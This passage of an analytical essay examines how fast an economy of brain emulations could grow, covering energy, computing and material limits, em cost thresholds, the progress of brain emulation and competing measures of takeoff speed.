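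Drawing on existing coal and gas plants would not remove this limit, because making a panel takes the same energy whatever the source. If the world put all the energy it now uses into making panels with an energy payback time of one year, it would still need a year to double its energy supply. To grow faster, the economy would have to make better panels or build another kind of power source with a shorter payback time.

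Philipps and Warmuth report that manufacturers use much less silicon per watt than before, and that the efficiency of commercial modules has risen from about 17% to just under 25% in ten years. The price of panels falls by 26.7% each time cumulative production doubles. The energy needed to make a panel will probably fall more slowly, because part of the fall in price comes from cheaper labour and larger factories, and purifying silicon will always take a good deal of heat. Even if energy use fell as quickly as price, it would take about seven more doublings of production to cut the energy payback time from a year to the 44 days that monthly growth requires.

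The bound does not currently limit solar power. Solar generation grew 30% in 2025, according to the Energy Institute. If a panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, growth at that rate uses only about a quarter of the energy that existing panels produce.

### How much power an em needs

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. An em's power use depends on how much computing the emulation takes and how efficient the chips are. The amount of computing is by far the more uncertain factor.

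Zanichelli and colleagues describe how the computation needed to emulate a brain rises with the detail of the neuron model. The simplest common model, in which a neuron adds up incoming signals and fires when they reach a threshold, takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per neuron for each millisecond of simulated time. For 86 billion neurons, this is 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, a range that includes Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ for the brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged particles through the cell membrane, can take more than a thousand operations per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ per second for a brain. Dividing each neuron into several compartments can bring the total to the 10¹⁸ that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated.

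An AI chip of the current generation performs roughly 2 trillion low-precision operations for each joule of energy.

| Operations per second | Power for one em | Compared with a brain | Ems that today's world energy use could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 500 watts | 25 times | 38 billion |
| 10¹⁷ | 50 kilowatts | 2,500 times | 380 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 500 kilowatts | 25,000 times | 38 million |

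The last column assumes that all the world's energy becomes electricity and that ems get all of it. Real power needs would be higher than the table shows. For mammal-sized brains, Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the connections between chips as the main bottlenecks, ahead of processing speed, so chips would spend much of their time and power moving data.

If each em used 500 watts, energy would hardly limit the number of ems. World energy use averages about 2,300 watts per person, so an em would need less than a quarter of that to think, and it could do without heating, food and a car. Its electricity would cost about €175 a year at 4 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Philipps and Warmuth give as typical for large solar plants.

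An em that needed 500 kilowatts would cost €175,000 a year to power. That might still be worth paying for an excellent engineer who never slept, but not for most workers. The limit on the number of ems would also be much tighter, because all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface could power only about 190 billion of them, around 23 for each person alive today. An economy of such expensive ems would need more efficient computers well before it needed more land for solar panels.

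### Landauer's limit and reversible computing

There is a lot of room for more efficient computers. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat,

E = kT × ln 2

where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One arithmetic operation on a current chip uses more than 100 million times as much.

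The real gap is smaller, because a single operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, chips could still become about 170,000 times more efficient before reaching the limit. An em that took 10¹⁸ operations per second would then run on about 3 watts, less than a brain uses. Nobody knows how to build such a chip, and practical obstacles may well stop progress much earlier. Cooling the chips wouldn't help on Earth, since a refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the lower temperature saves.

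Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. A 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, and the output doesn't show which. A reversible computer keeps enough information to recover the inputs from every output. After copying out the answer, it clears its memory by running the calculation backwards instead of erasing it. In principle, this can bring the heat per operation arbitrarily close to zero.

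The price is speed. In reversible designs, the energy lost in each operation falls roughly in proportion to how slowly the circuit runs. At half the speed, each operation wastes half as much energy, but the owner needs twice as many circuits to get the same work done. If an operation takes time t, its cost is

hardware cost × t + energy cost / t

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, which agrees with Hanson's expectation that an em would spend about as much on hardware as on power and cooling.

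Reversible computing would therefore help much more with the limit on the economy's size than with the limit on how fast it grows. It lets a given supply of energy run more ems, but each em then needs more hardware. An economy trying to double every month is short of equipment as well as energy, so it would have to run its circuits fast, even though that produces more heat. Slow, reversible computers make more sense once growth has nearly stopped.

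### Hot cities

Ems could get rid of their heat more easily by spreading out across the planet, but Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, expects most of them to crowd into a few large cities because the speed of light limits how quickly they can communicate. Two people on opposite sides of the Earth can meet in virtual reality without noticing much delay. Ems that think 16 times as fast would notice a delay beyond about 1,000 kilometres, and those that think 256 times as fast would notice one beyond about 60. By the same rule, kilo-ems, which run a thousand times faster than people, would have to be within about 15 kilometres of one another to avoid a noticeable delay. Hanson pictures cities built in rings, with the fastest minds and most expensive sites in the middle.

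Power use rises in proportion to speed, so each kilo-em needs 500 kilowatts even on the lowest estimate in the table. A million of them in a district 15 kilometres across would use 500 gigawatts and give off about 15 times as much heat per square metre as the average sunlight on the ground. Air could not carry that heat away, and in *The Age of Em* Hanson describes pipes carrying liquid coolant through the city. If the coolant were water and warmed by 50 °C, the district would need about 2,400 cubic metres of it every second, roughly the flow of the Rhine where it enters the Netherlands. The district would also need about 11,000 square kilometres of solar panels, some 60 times its area.

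All of this looks possible for a coastal city, but it would need pumps, pipes and power lines on a larger scale than anyone has built, and these would have to double along with the rest of the economy.

### Raw materials

Metals are unlikely to run out in the way that sunlight could. The world makes about 2 billion tonnes of steel a year. Twelve doublings would raise this to about 8 trillion tonnes a year, while the top kilometre of rock under the continents contains roughly 20,000 trillion tonnes of iron. The rare-earth metals used in electronics are present at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, and Trammell and Korinek expect no permanent shortage of them as long as there is enough energy to mine and refine them.

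*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* argues more generally that, with sufficiently advanced technology, the separate limits on different resources would merge into a single limit on energy, because energy can replace almost any missing material. Davidson and Hadshar also expect energy, rather than raw materials, to determine how many robots the Earth can hold.

Poor ore would still slow the economy down. Typical copper ore contains about 0.6% copper, and ordinary rock contains about a hundredth of that. Using ordinary rock would mean digging up and crushing about a hundred times as much material for each tonne of metal. The extra energy would lengthen the payback time of everything that contains copper, including power plants, and so raise the minimum doubling time. Mining also needs more capital per unit of output than most industries. In Binder's estimates,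 however, more expensive mining and energy together add only about a month to the doubling time.

Recycling can't supply much of the economy's raw material until growth slows, because scrap comes from equipment built when the economy was much smaller. If machines last ten years and output doubles every year, perfect recycling would supply about a thousandth of the metal that new machines need. Ems could also take apart old cars and empty buildings, but that would help only in the first few doublings.

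### More output from the same energy

Energy use has grown more slowly than output in the past, but all the counts of remaining doublings assume that the two grow at the same rate. Over the last 75 years, the world economy grew 14-fold while its energy use grew sixfold, according to the Energy Institute, so each doubling of output took about two-thirds of a doubling of energy use. If that continued, 12 doublings of energy use would allow about 18 doublings of output, or a year and a half of growth at Hanson's pace.

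The most recent figures are more favourable still. Energy demand rose by only 1.3% in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, while the world economy grew by 3.5%. But demand grew slowly partly because milder weather reduced the need for cooling, and one year is weak evidence of a trend.

An em economy might improve its energy efficiency much faster than the historical average, because computers improve so much faster than engines or furnaces. If the energy needed to run an em fell a thousandfold, the same power supply could run a thousand times as many. Manufacturing is harder to improve, because smelting metal and baking cement have minimum energy requirements set by chemistry. The fastest-growing economy in Binder's model also devotes far more of its output to machinery and construction than today's economy does, so an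 em economy might well need more energy per unit of output at first.

Growth could continue for a while after energy became scarce, because energy's price would rise and companies would put more effort into saving it. If other inputs could replace energy fairly easily, the limited supply of sunlight would slow the economy gradually, as the fixed supply of land does in the growth models. Otherwise, output would level off soon after the energy supply did. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* expects advanced technology to loosen the limits at first, but warns that faster growth could soon use up the extra room.

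### Growth in space

Nachtrieb and Smith (Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin) calculate that energy use could double about 44 times before it matched the Sun's entire output. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so leaving the Earth would add about 31 of those doublings. They would take 31 years if the economy doubled every year and just over two and a half years if it doubled every month.

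Ems are better suited to space than people are because they need no air or food and can send their work down from orbit as data. Their heat also stays off the planet. Nachtrieb and Smith note that SpaceX has already applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres. They mention free cooling as one attraction, but a computer in space has to radiate all its heat because a vacuum carries none away. A radiator at room temperature gives off at most about 460 watts per square metre from each side. An em using 500 watts would therefore need about one square metre of one-sided radiator, and one using 500 kilowatts would need more than a thousand.

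Putting solar panels in space could also speed up growth. A panel in constant sunlight above the atmosphere receives about seven times as much light as an average spot on the ground. If making a panel took as much energy as it would produce in a year on the ground, it would recover that energy in about seven weeks in space, and the shortest possible doubling time would fall to about five weeks, close to Hanson's month. This leaves out the energy needed to launch the panels. To avoid launching panels from Earth, the economy would need mines and factories in space, which would themselves need equipment from Earth to get started. With present rockets, a shipment to Mars takes about seven months, during which an economy that doubled monthly would grow more than a hundredfold.

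Distance would also divide such an economy. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, which a kilo-em would experience as 43 minutes. Other stars are too far away to help much. Nachtrieb and Smith point out that steady exponential growth requires the frontier to move outward ever faster, until it would have to exceed the speed of light. If the economy doubled every year, the frontier would reach that limit about 4.3 light years from the Sun, roughly the distance to the nearest star. With monthly doubling, it would do so less than a tenth of the way there.

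## From the first costly emulations to an economy run by them

The first em would probably cost far more to run than any employee earns and would have no effect on growth until it became cheaper. The speed of the transition to an em economy depends on how fast that cost falls and on whether computers are already cheap when scientists learn to copy a brain.

### The cost threshold

An em is worth running in a job once its hardware and energy cost less than the wage it replaces. A copy of a surgeon needs about the same computer as a copy of a cleaner, so the first ems would do only the best-paid work. Their bodies would also limit them. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson expected early ems with crude eyes and fingers to write novels or do mathematics, and he expected human janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers.

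The most detailed recent cost estimate comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong post whose author did many of the calculations with the AI model Claude. It starts from a detailed neuron model. Simulating a human brain in real time with this model takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, nearly all for synapses, the connections between neurons. Skipping idle synapses and calculating less precisely reduces this to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸.

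Memory then becomes the main constraint, because storing the state of all the synapses takes 3 to 5 petabytes. The post estimates that each em needs about 20,000 H100 chips. Renting them at $2 an hour each costs $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 an hour for a senior knowledge worker.

Based on operations alone, a rate of 10¹⁸ per second required 264 chips at Binder's server prices, about a seventy-fifth of 20,000. But even 20,000 chips may be too few, because an H100 holds 80 gigabytes and storing 3 petabytes would take 37,500 of them. Newer chips hold 288 gigabytes, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so about 10,000 of those would be enough.

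The same chips could run the em up to about five times faster than a person, which lowers the cost to $8,000 per hour of work. At a hundred times human speed, a single message between chips would take as long as the whole calculation step. Hanson's typical em, who thinks a thousand times faster than a person, would therefore need a different kind of computer, not just more of today's chips.

If computing prices halve every two years, ems would become competitive in the following order:

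| Pay per hour | Wait if an em costs $40,000 per hour of work | Wait if it costs $8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 11 years | 6 years |
| $200 | 15 years | 11 years |
| $35 | 20 years | 16 years |
| $15 | 23 years | 18 years |

Better software could shorten these waits. In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) expected the first successful project to cut costs by several orders of magnitude quite easily, because the first em would simulate more detail than it needed. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could make an em a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane would also know enough to improve its mind. Hanson's expectation is reasonable if most of the detail is unnecessary, but nobody yet knows how much of it is.

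Existing computers would limit the number of ems when the threshold is first crossed. At that point an em costs exactly as much as the worker it replaces, so the number of ems those computers can run equals their total hourly rent divided by the hourly wage. The LessWrong post uses a forecast of 40 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026. At $2 an hour each, these computers could support 400,000 ems in $200-an-hour jobs, however much computing each em needed. If the ems worked around the clock, they would do the work of about 1.8 million people.

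In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a reply to Hanson, Carl Shulman expected that a government that took over its country's server farms would run many millions of copies at once. That would require much more computing power than exists today, or ems that cost much less than the threshold.

Hanson also expected regulators and customers to take months or years to accept ems. Shulman pointed out that a company could avoid much of this delay by having ems make music, games and books, then selling them online without saying who made them. The sales would pay for more computers, but they would not allow ems to work in hospitals or on building sites.

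### Replacing people job by job

In the simplest version of Hanson's 2001 growth model, machines become able to do every job at the same time. In a second version, they take over gradually. Hanson ranks jobs by people's advantage over machines, a, the number of machine workers needed to match one person in that job. Machines do the fraction b of jobs where this advantage is smallest, and people do the rest.

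Each job receives an equal share of spending. If there are M machines and H people, the machines spread evenly over their jobs, with M/b in each, and the people likewise, with H/(1 − b) in each. At the border between the two groups, people and machines are equally good value, so they must produce the same amount:

a(b) × H/(1 − b) = M/b

Rearranging gives the number of machines per person:

M/H = a(b) × b/(1 − b)

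In Hanson's example, machines go from doing 25% of jobs to 75%. The term b/(1 − b) rises ninefold, from one-third to 3. If people's advantage is three times as large in the later job as in the earlier one, the economy needs 27 times as many machines per person.

A roughly 27-fold increase in the number of machines takes four years, because three changes multiply together. Computer prices halve every two years, so after four years the same money buys four times as many machines. If output per person grows 22% a year, there is 2.2 times as much money to spend. Machines also do three times as many jobs, so they receive three times the share of spending.

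Hanson assumes the 22%, but his model produces similar figures. With the exponents from the simpler version, and people's advantage rising evenly from job to job, output per person grows about 16% a year when machines do a quarter of the jobs and about 36% when they do three-quarters. Both figures depend on the model's assumption that machines can be built instantly. The table also shows how long the change would take at a more familiar growth rate.

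| Rise in people's advantage from the earlier job to the later one | Rise needed in machines per person | Time at 22% growth | Time at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9-fold | 2 years | 3 years |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 4 years | 6 years |
| 30-fold | 270-fold | 8 years | 12 years |
| 300-fold | 2,700-fold | 12 years | 19 years |

The four-year result therefore depends more on people's advantage being similar across jobs than on rapid growth. That similarity is doubtful for AI, which can be very good at one task and poor at another. It is more plausible for ems, which bring the same human abilities to every job. Among desk jobs, the main difference would be pay. Even if pay differed sixfold between the jobs ems took over earlier and those they took over later, the change would take about eight years at 2% growth. Manual jobs would take longer if good robot bodies were still expensive.

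### Which technology arrives last

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap divided brain emulation into three parts: scanning a brain, turning the scan into a working model, and running the model on a computer. Making an em requires all three, and whichever is ready last largely determines how abrupt the change is.

Suppose computing power is the last requirement to be met, so scientists can already scan and model a brain but have to wait for a big enough computer. The first emulation then takes up the largest machine its makers can afford, leaving little hardware for copies. The number of copies grows only as computers get cheaper. People would also have plenty of warning, because emulated mice and monkeys would come first.

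If scanning or modelling is the last technology that ems need, computers will have kept getting cheaper in the meantime. The first em may then already cost much less than a worker, and its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. This surplus of cheap computers is called a hardware overhang. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) developed the argument for AI in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, and Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), applies it to ems as well. He concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth. Hanson had already warned in 1994 that delaying ems might make their arrival more sudden.

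Sandberg later quantified these possibilities in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. His program simulated 100,000 possible futures, randomly varying the level of detail an em needs, the project's budget, the future price of computing, and how long scanning and neuroscience take. In the futures where ems arrive, the median arrival date is 2064, and half the arrivals fall between 2053 and 2080. The table shows which technology came last under each of two sets of historical computer prices.

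| Last to arrive | Main price data | Older price data | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 56% | 32% | Ems start expensive, after plenty of warning |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% | Ems may be cheap at once, with little warning |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% | Ems may be cheap at once, copied from a few brains |

Sandberg estimates that an em starts to compete with people when its computer costs about $1 million. If computing is the last of the required technologies to arrive, the first em costs between $1 million and $1 billion. At the top of that range, prices would have to keep halving for another 20 years to reach $1 million. If another technology arrives last, $1 million often buys many ems straight away. The number is typically below a thousand, but it is several billion or more in a quarter of cases and at least 10¹⁶ in a tenth. Sandberg is unsure how plausible the most extreme results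 are.

Sandberg says the percentages depend heavily on the model, and most of the inputs are his own guesses. In his simulation, emulation tends to arrive later when computing is the last technology to be ready, the reverse of what he and Shulman expected for AI. He got this result partly because he assumed that serious work on scanning would begin within 30 years.

Ems are also more likely than most inventions to arrive abruptly, because a partly working em is of little use to an employer. A comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, compares the project to picking the lock on a store of advanced technology, where better lockpicks bring no benefit until the door opens and everything inside becomes available at once.

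### Where brain emulation stands

Recent evidence suggests that enough computing power for brain emulation will be available before the other requirements are all met. Zanichelli and colleagues identify a shortage of experimental data as the main obstacle to better brain models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

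Scientists have complete wiring diagrams of the brains of the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. For mice, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. A human sample of similar size contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked 104 of them. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, usually too slowly to catch individual signals.

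Mapping has become much cheaper. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm diagram to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and human checking another $7 billion to $21 billion.

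AI is reducing the cost of checking. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest methods bring it down to about the cost of imaging. If AI did nearly all of the checking, the remaining expense would be the scan. The LessWrong post estimates that scanning a human brain would cost roughly $4 billion, using about 16,000 microscopes for a year. This estimate relies on combining two techniques that work separately but that nobody has yet combined at the necessary resolution.

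Learning is a harder problem. A scan shows how a brain is connected at one moment, but not how the connections change with experience. Most existing models leave these changes out. The LessWrong post estimates that an em with fixed connections might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. It could not remember a conversation with a customer, let alone learn a new job.

The rules for these changes also have to be accurate. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and small genetic differences all alter how people learn and feel, so an em with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person on drugs. No one knows how many measurements of how neurons change are needed, but a million would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

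Simulations have advanced further than the data behind them. In 2024, researchers simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips at about a 120th of real speed, but they were testing computing power and did not copy anyone's brain. The best simulated worm moves realistically but cannot learn, even though biologists have had the real worm's wiring diagram for almost 40 years.

Zanichelli and colleagues think faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons may be possible within a decade, for a few hundred million dollars. A human emulation is "likely a few decades away", according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

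If that is right, there could be a large overhang. If an em would cost $40,000 an hour to run today and prices halve every two years, it would cost $1,250 an hour in 2036, $39 in 2046 and $1.22 in 2056. An em that arrived in 2036 would be too expensive for almost any job, so the change would be gradual. The change would be abrupt if ems first arrived in 2056, because they could undercut nearly every worker in rich countries, and computers with the same total rental value as today's AI chips could run about 65 million copies.

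### Less than five years

Hanson has claimed that the whole transition would take less than five years. One argument for this comes from his growth modes. In an excerpt from his 2008 essay on Econlib, he considers a transition as gradual, "in power-law terms", as the Industrial Revolution. A number in his formula for joining two modes measures this gradualness and can be used to estimate how long the next transition would last. The table shows how long the new mode's weight in the growth rate takes to rise from 10% to 90%.

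| The new economy doubles every | As gradual as farming to industry | As sharp as hunting to farming |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2.6 years | 5 weeks |
| 1 month | 5.7 years | 2.7 months |
| 1 year | 72 years | 2.8 years |

If the next transition is as gradual as the last one, it will take less than five years only if the new economy doubles in just under four weeks or faster. Monthly doubling would be slightly too slow to fit Hanson's claim. With yearly doubling, the transition would take a lifetime. Anyone who accepts growth theory's slower forecasts therefore needs another reason to expect a quick transition, such as the job-by-job model.

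A gradual transition to monthly doublings also conflicts with limits on energy. The economy would double about 34 times on the way from 10% to 90%. Sunlight allows only 12 doublings, which the economy would complete in a little over three years, when it was still doubling about every seven weeks. To reach a monthly pace on Earth, it would have to make the transition more sharply than it did during the Industrial Revolution, or use much less energy per unit of output.

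Hanson later allowed more time. In a recap of his views, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects a transition of "roughly a decade", after which the economy doubles every few months or faster. He has studied the transition less closely than the period after it. In his 2012 talk, he chose to describe the em world "once things have settled down a bit".

### If capable AI comes first

Hanson originally assumed that designing an intelligent machine would be harder than copying a brain. In 1994 he imagined that people would learn to model small parts of the brain long before they understood intelligence, much as a programmer can move software to a new computer without knowing how the software works. His 2008 scenario also left out other forms of machine intelligence.

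Ems now look unlikely to arrive before human-level AI. The LessWrong post forecasts AI with human-level general abilities within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, while a human em is probably decades away. Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, is also earlier than most estimates for ems.

Hanson has been less confident about AI. The topics listed for his interview on The Cognitive Revolution include full human-level AI "in the next 60-90 years". That is not much sooner than the century or so he allowed for ems in MIT Technology Review's *Human legacies when robots rule the earth*. But in his later recap, he names AI as the most likely cause of the next transition and mentions emulations as only one form it might take.

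If AI can already do a job, an em has to be cheaper than both the AI and the person. The 20,000 chips that one em needs could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The LessWrong post estimates that an em would cost about a million times as much as AI to write a short memo. More efficient ems would narrow the gap, but AI developers have more freedom to cut costs.

If AI came before emulations, the growth forecasts would still apply, but the faster growth would start with AI, and the transition would follow the uneven order in which AI learns different jobs. Emulations would add little unless they could do something AI couldn't.

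Ems might be valuable if AI left a small amount of essential work undone. Suppose AI made 95% of output free and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.5. The value of an hour spent on the remaining 5% would rise as much as 400-fold, so work that pays $35 an hour today would pay up to $14,000. Even an em that cost $8,000 per hour of work could be worth running, and enough ems could remove the ceiling on growth. This scenario requires AI to be excellent at nearly everything but still unable to do something that a human mind can.

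AI would also speed up the research needed to make ems, but parts of it would stay slow. Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, preparing a brain for scanning takes weeks, and researchers would want to test the whole process on mice first. According to the LessWrong post, even superintelligent AI would need at least six months to produce a human em, and more realistically over a year. If AI had already made the economy double every month, output would have grown 4,096-fold in that year, and most of the growth Hanson expected from ems would be over before the first em started work.

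## Whether such growth counts as a slow or a fast takeoff

People who study machine intelligence use "takeoff" to mean the transition from today's economy or machine ability to a far more powerful one. They argue about its speed mainly because a slow takeoff would leave people more time to react. Some expect emulations to bring a slower takeoff than other kinds of machine intelligence would. But takeoff speed has several competing measures, and the same emulation economy can be slow by one and fast by another.

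### From human-level minds to gradual change

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the case for a gentler takeoff in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as one of three claimed advantages of developing emulations first. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. An em starts at human level, because it is a copy of a human mind.
2. Nobody knows how to make it much cleverer.
3. So machine ability rises gradually from human level.
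4. So the world changes gradually.

The first premise is true by definition. Hanson accepts the second, since he assumes that ems allow only limited tweaks. Bostrom was less sure because, although making the first em takes a huge scanning effort, improving it is a software problem. Programmers could simply add neurons to part of the cortex and see what happened.

Even if both premises are true, the third step doesn't follow. The work that ems do is

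number of ems × their speed × the work one em does at human speed

The premises limit only the last factor, how clever each em is. A law firm that runs 10,000 copies of its best lawyer can handle 10,000 times as many cases without employing anyone cleverer than before. The argument for a gradual change therefore needs another premise, that the number and speed of ems will also rise slowly.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom saw no clear reason why ems would slow the takeoff, but he suggested two possibilities. Ems might surpass people only in speed and numbers, not in quality, which is the second premise again. Or they might need more computing than AI of the same ability, so fewer could run on existing computers. The second possibility could supply the missing step, but only if computers are still expensive when the first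 em arrives. In Sandberg's simulations, they were still expensive in roughly a third to just over half of the futures with ems, depending on the price data. The post also describes emulation as unusually likely to progress abruptly, which is a reason to expect a faster takeoff.

Ems could well bring a slower takeoff than an AI that redesigns itself and still double the economy every month. They might not delay such an AI for long. Bostrom expected a second transition, from ems to more advanced AI, though a less explosive one because ems would already be fast and numerous. Hanson, in the recap quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, thinks another jump to even faster growth might plausibly follow within a year or two of the first.

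### Time from human level to superintelligence

Bostrom measured takeoffs in calendar time, from when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult who has modern information and tools to when machine ability vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) restates his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days).

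By a rough calculation, the AI chips expected by the end of 2026 could run enough ems to do the work of about 1.8 million people when ems first become competitive in jobs that pay $200 an hour. The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers, so ems would need 11 doublings to match them. Bostrom put no number on "vastly", but if it means a thousand times, ems would need another ten doublings. The 21 doublings would take 21 months at one a month, which is a moderate takeoff, or 21 years at one a year, which is a slow one.

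But the result depends at least as much on when the timing starts. If the first em costs $40,000 an hour and computing prices halve every two years, it takes about 15 years before ems can compete even for the $200-an-hour jobs. The takeoff would then be slow, or nearly so, even if the economy went on to double every month. At the other extreme, in some futures in Sandberg's simulation, $1 million buys several billion ems at once. Ems could then outnumber human workers as soon as their owners had found enough machines and copied the files. We can therefore infer little about an em economy's growth rate from how long a takeoff lasts by Bostrom's measure.

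In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. He predicted that this would take about three years for AI, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. A good em would reach both thresholds on the same day, because it can do all the thinking its original could, and a few more scans would cover the other professions. If "readily" also means more cheaply than a person, the transition takes longer. Computing has to become about 13 times cheaper for ems to go from undercutting people in $200-an-hour jobs to undercutting them in $15-an-hour jobs, which takes seven and a half years if prices halve every two years.

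### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano proposed a test that uses only world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year doubling begins. He applies the same rule to other pairs of intervals, such as eight years and two. Output must grow about 19% a year to double in four years. It now grows about 3% a year, so a takeoff in this sense has not begun.

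"Slow" is a confusing word for this. Christiano's slow takeoff could be over in a few years. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that people use the word to mean smooth, although a smooth takeoff may well finish sooner than an abrupt one. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point with the example of Mount Everest's face, which is gradual and continuous but still steep.

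AI Impacts applied the test to history, looking for periods when world output doubled without first doubling over an interval four times as long. It found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. The Industrial Revolution was slow by this measure. The output estimates for both cases come mostly from De Long's series, so they are as unreliable as other prehistoric figures. Still, a fast takeoff would be the first in about 5,000 years.

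#### The threshold

How quickly can growth speed up and still pass? Suppose the growth rate itself rises exponentially, doubling every T years. Each year then contains x times as many doublings of output as the year after it, where

x = 2^(−1/T)

The first one-year doubling contains exactly one doubling. The four years before it contain x + x² + x³ + x⁴ doublings, so the takeoff is slow if

x + x² + x³ + x⁴ ≥ 1

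This holds when x is at least 0.519, which makes T at least 1.06 years. The four-year doubling therefore comes first only if the growth rate takes at least about 13 months to double.

If the economy's doubling time falls from 15 years to one month, its growth rate rises 180-fold, or seven and a half doublings. At the threshold pace, this takes about eight years.

| Time from a 15-year to a one-month doubling time | Growth rate doubles every | Rise in output over the four years before the first one-year doubling | Takeoff |
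|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 months | 1.5-fold | Fast |
| 8 years | 13 months | 2-fold | On the boundary |
| 10 years | 16 months | 2.4-fold | Slow |

Hanson gives two estimates of the transition's length, less than five years, which would be a fast takeoff, and roughly a decade, which would be a slow one. His formula for joining growth modes can also give either result. If the change to monthly doublings were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would rise 2.1-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling, which is just enough to count as slow. If it were as sharp as the change from hunting to farming, output would rise far too little in those four years, and the takeoff would count as fast.

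The forecast of yearly doubling meets the test for a slow takeoff much more easily. If growth stops speeding up once the economy doubles every year, the transition has to last only about two years and eight months to count as slow. The main test does not apply to an economy that settles at a doubling every two years, because it never doubles in one. Under the version of the test that uses eight-year and two-year doublings, the transition would have to last a little over three years. In Hanson's job-by-job model, machines take four years just to go from doing a quarter of jobs to three-quarters, so a takeoff to yearly doubling would probably be slow unless ems were very cheap from the start.

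Limited energy makes any gradual transition harder, including a slow takeoff to monthly doublings. On the eight-year path, output doubles about 18 times before it reaches the monthly pace. Sunlight could support that much growth only if the economy kept saving energy as it has over the past 75 years. The five-year path needs fewer than 12 doublings, which sunlight could support even without such savings. An economy confined to the Earth could therefore meet the test for a slow takeoff but run short of energy before its output doubled in a month.

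#### When ems simply add to human output

Growth need not speed up along a smooth exponential. In comments on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano considered a simpler case in which machines are perfect substitutes for people and world output is the sum of what each produces. If machine output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when machine output rises from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, machine output rose from almost nothing to 100% of human output. With some growth in human output, that is enough to double world output. The boundary between a slow and a fast takeoff in this case is therefore a tripling of machine output every year.

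Ems whose output doubles every year stay below that threshold. If their output instead doubles every month, it grows 4,096-fold in a year. At the start of the year in which world output first doubled, these faster-growing ems would be producing only about 1/4,000 as much as people, too little to notice in national statistics. The main argument of the post Christiano was commenting on is that a technology can improve steadily for years while its share of the economy stays tiny, and then seem to arrive all at once.

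Christiano expects an AI takeoff to be slower than this sum implies, because people and AI together can produce more than the two would separately. He said even a modest effect of this kind would be enough to slow a takeoff significantly. The effect would probably be weaker with ems, because an em with a suitable body can replace a whole worker, while AI that is good at some tasks and poor at others needs human partners. Ems without good bodies would still need people for manual work, which could keep growth slow in the first years.

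Christiano gave a fast takeoff from AI a 30% probability when he proposed the test. In the later comments he raised it to between 40% and 50%, with nearly all of that probability in scenarios close to the boundary. A small change in how statisticians value AI research could move these scenarios across it. Measurement could also affect whether an em takeoff counts as fast or slow. Slow-growing human services hold down measured output, so a takeoff that was fast in factories might count as slow by that measure.

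### One project or the whole economy

Hanson cares more about who takes part in the takeoff than about how long it lasts. In his forecast, growth speeds up across the world economy, and each company accounts for only a small part of it. He contrasts this with a scenario he and Yudkowsky call "foom", in which one small project quickly grows from almost nothing to more power than everyone else combined.

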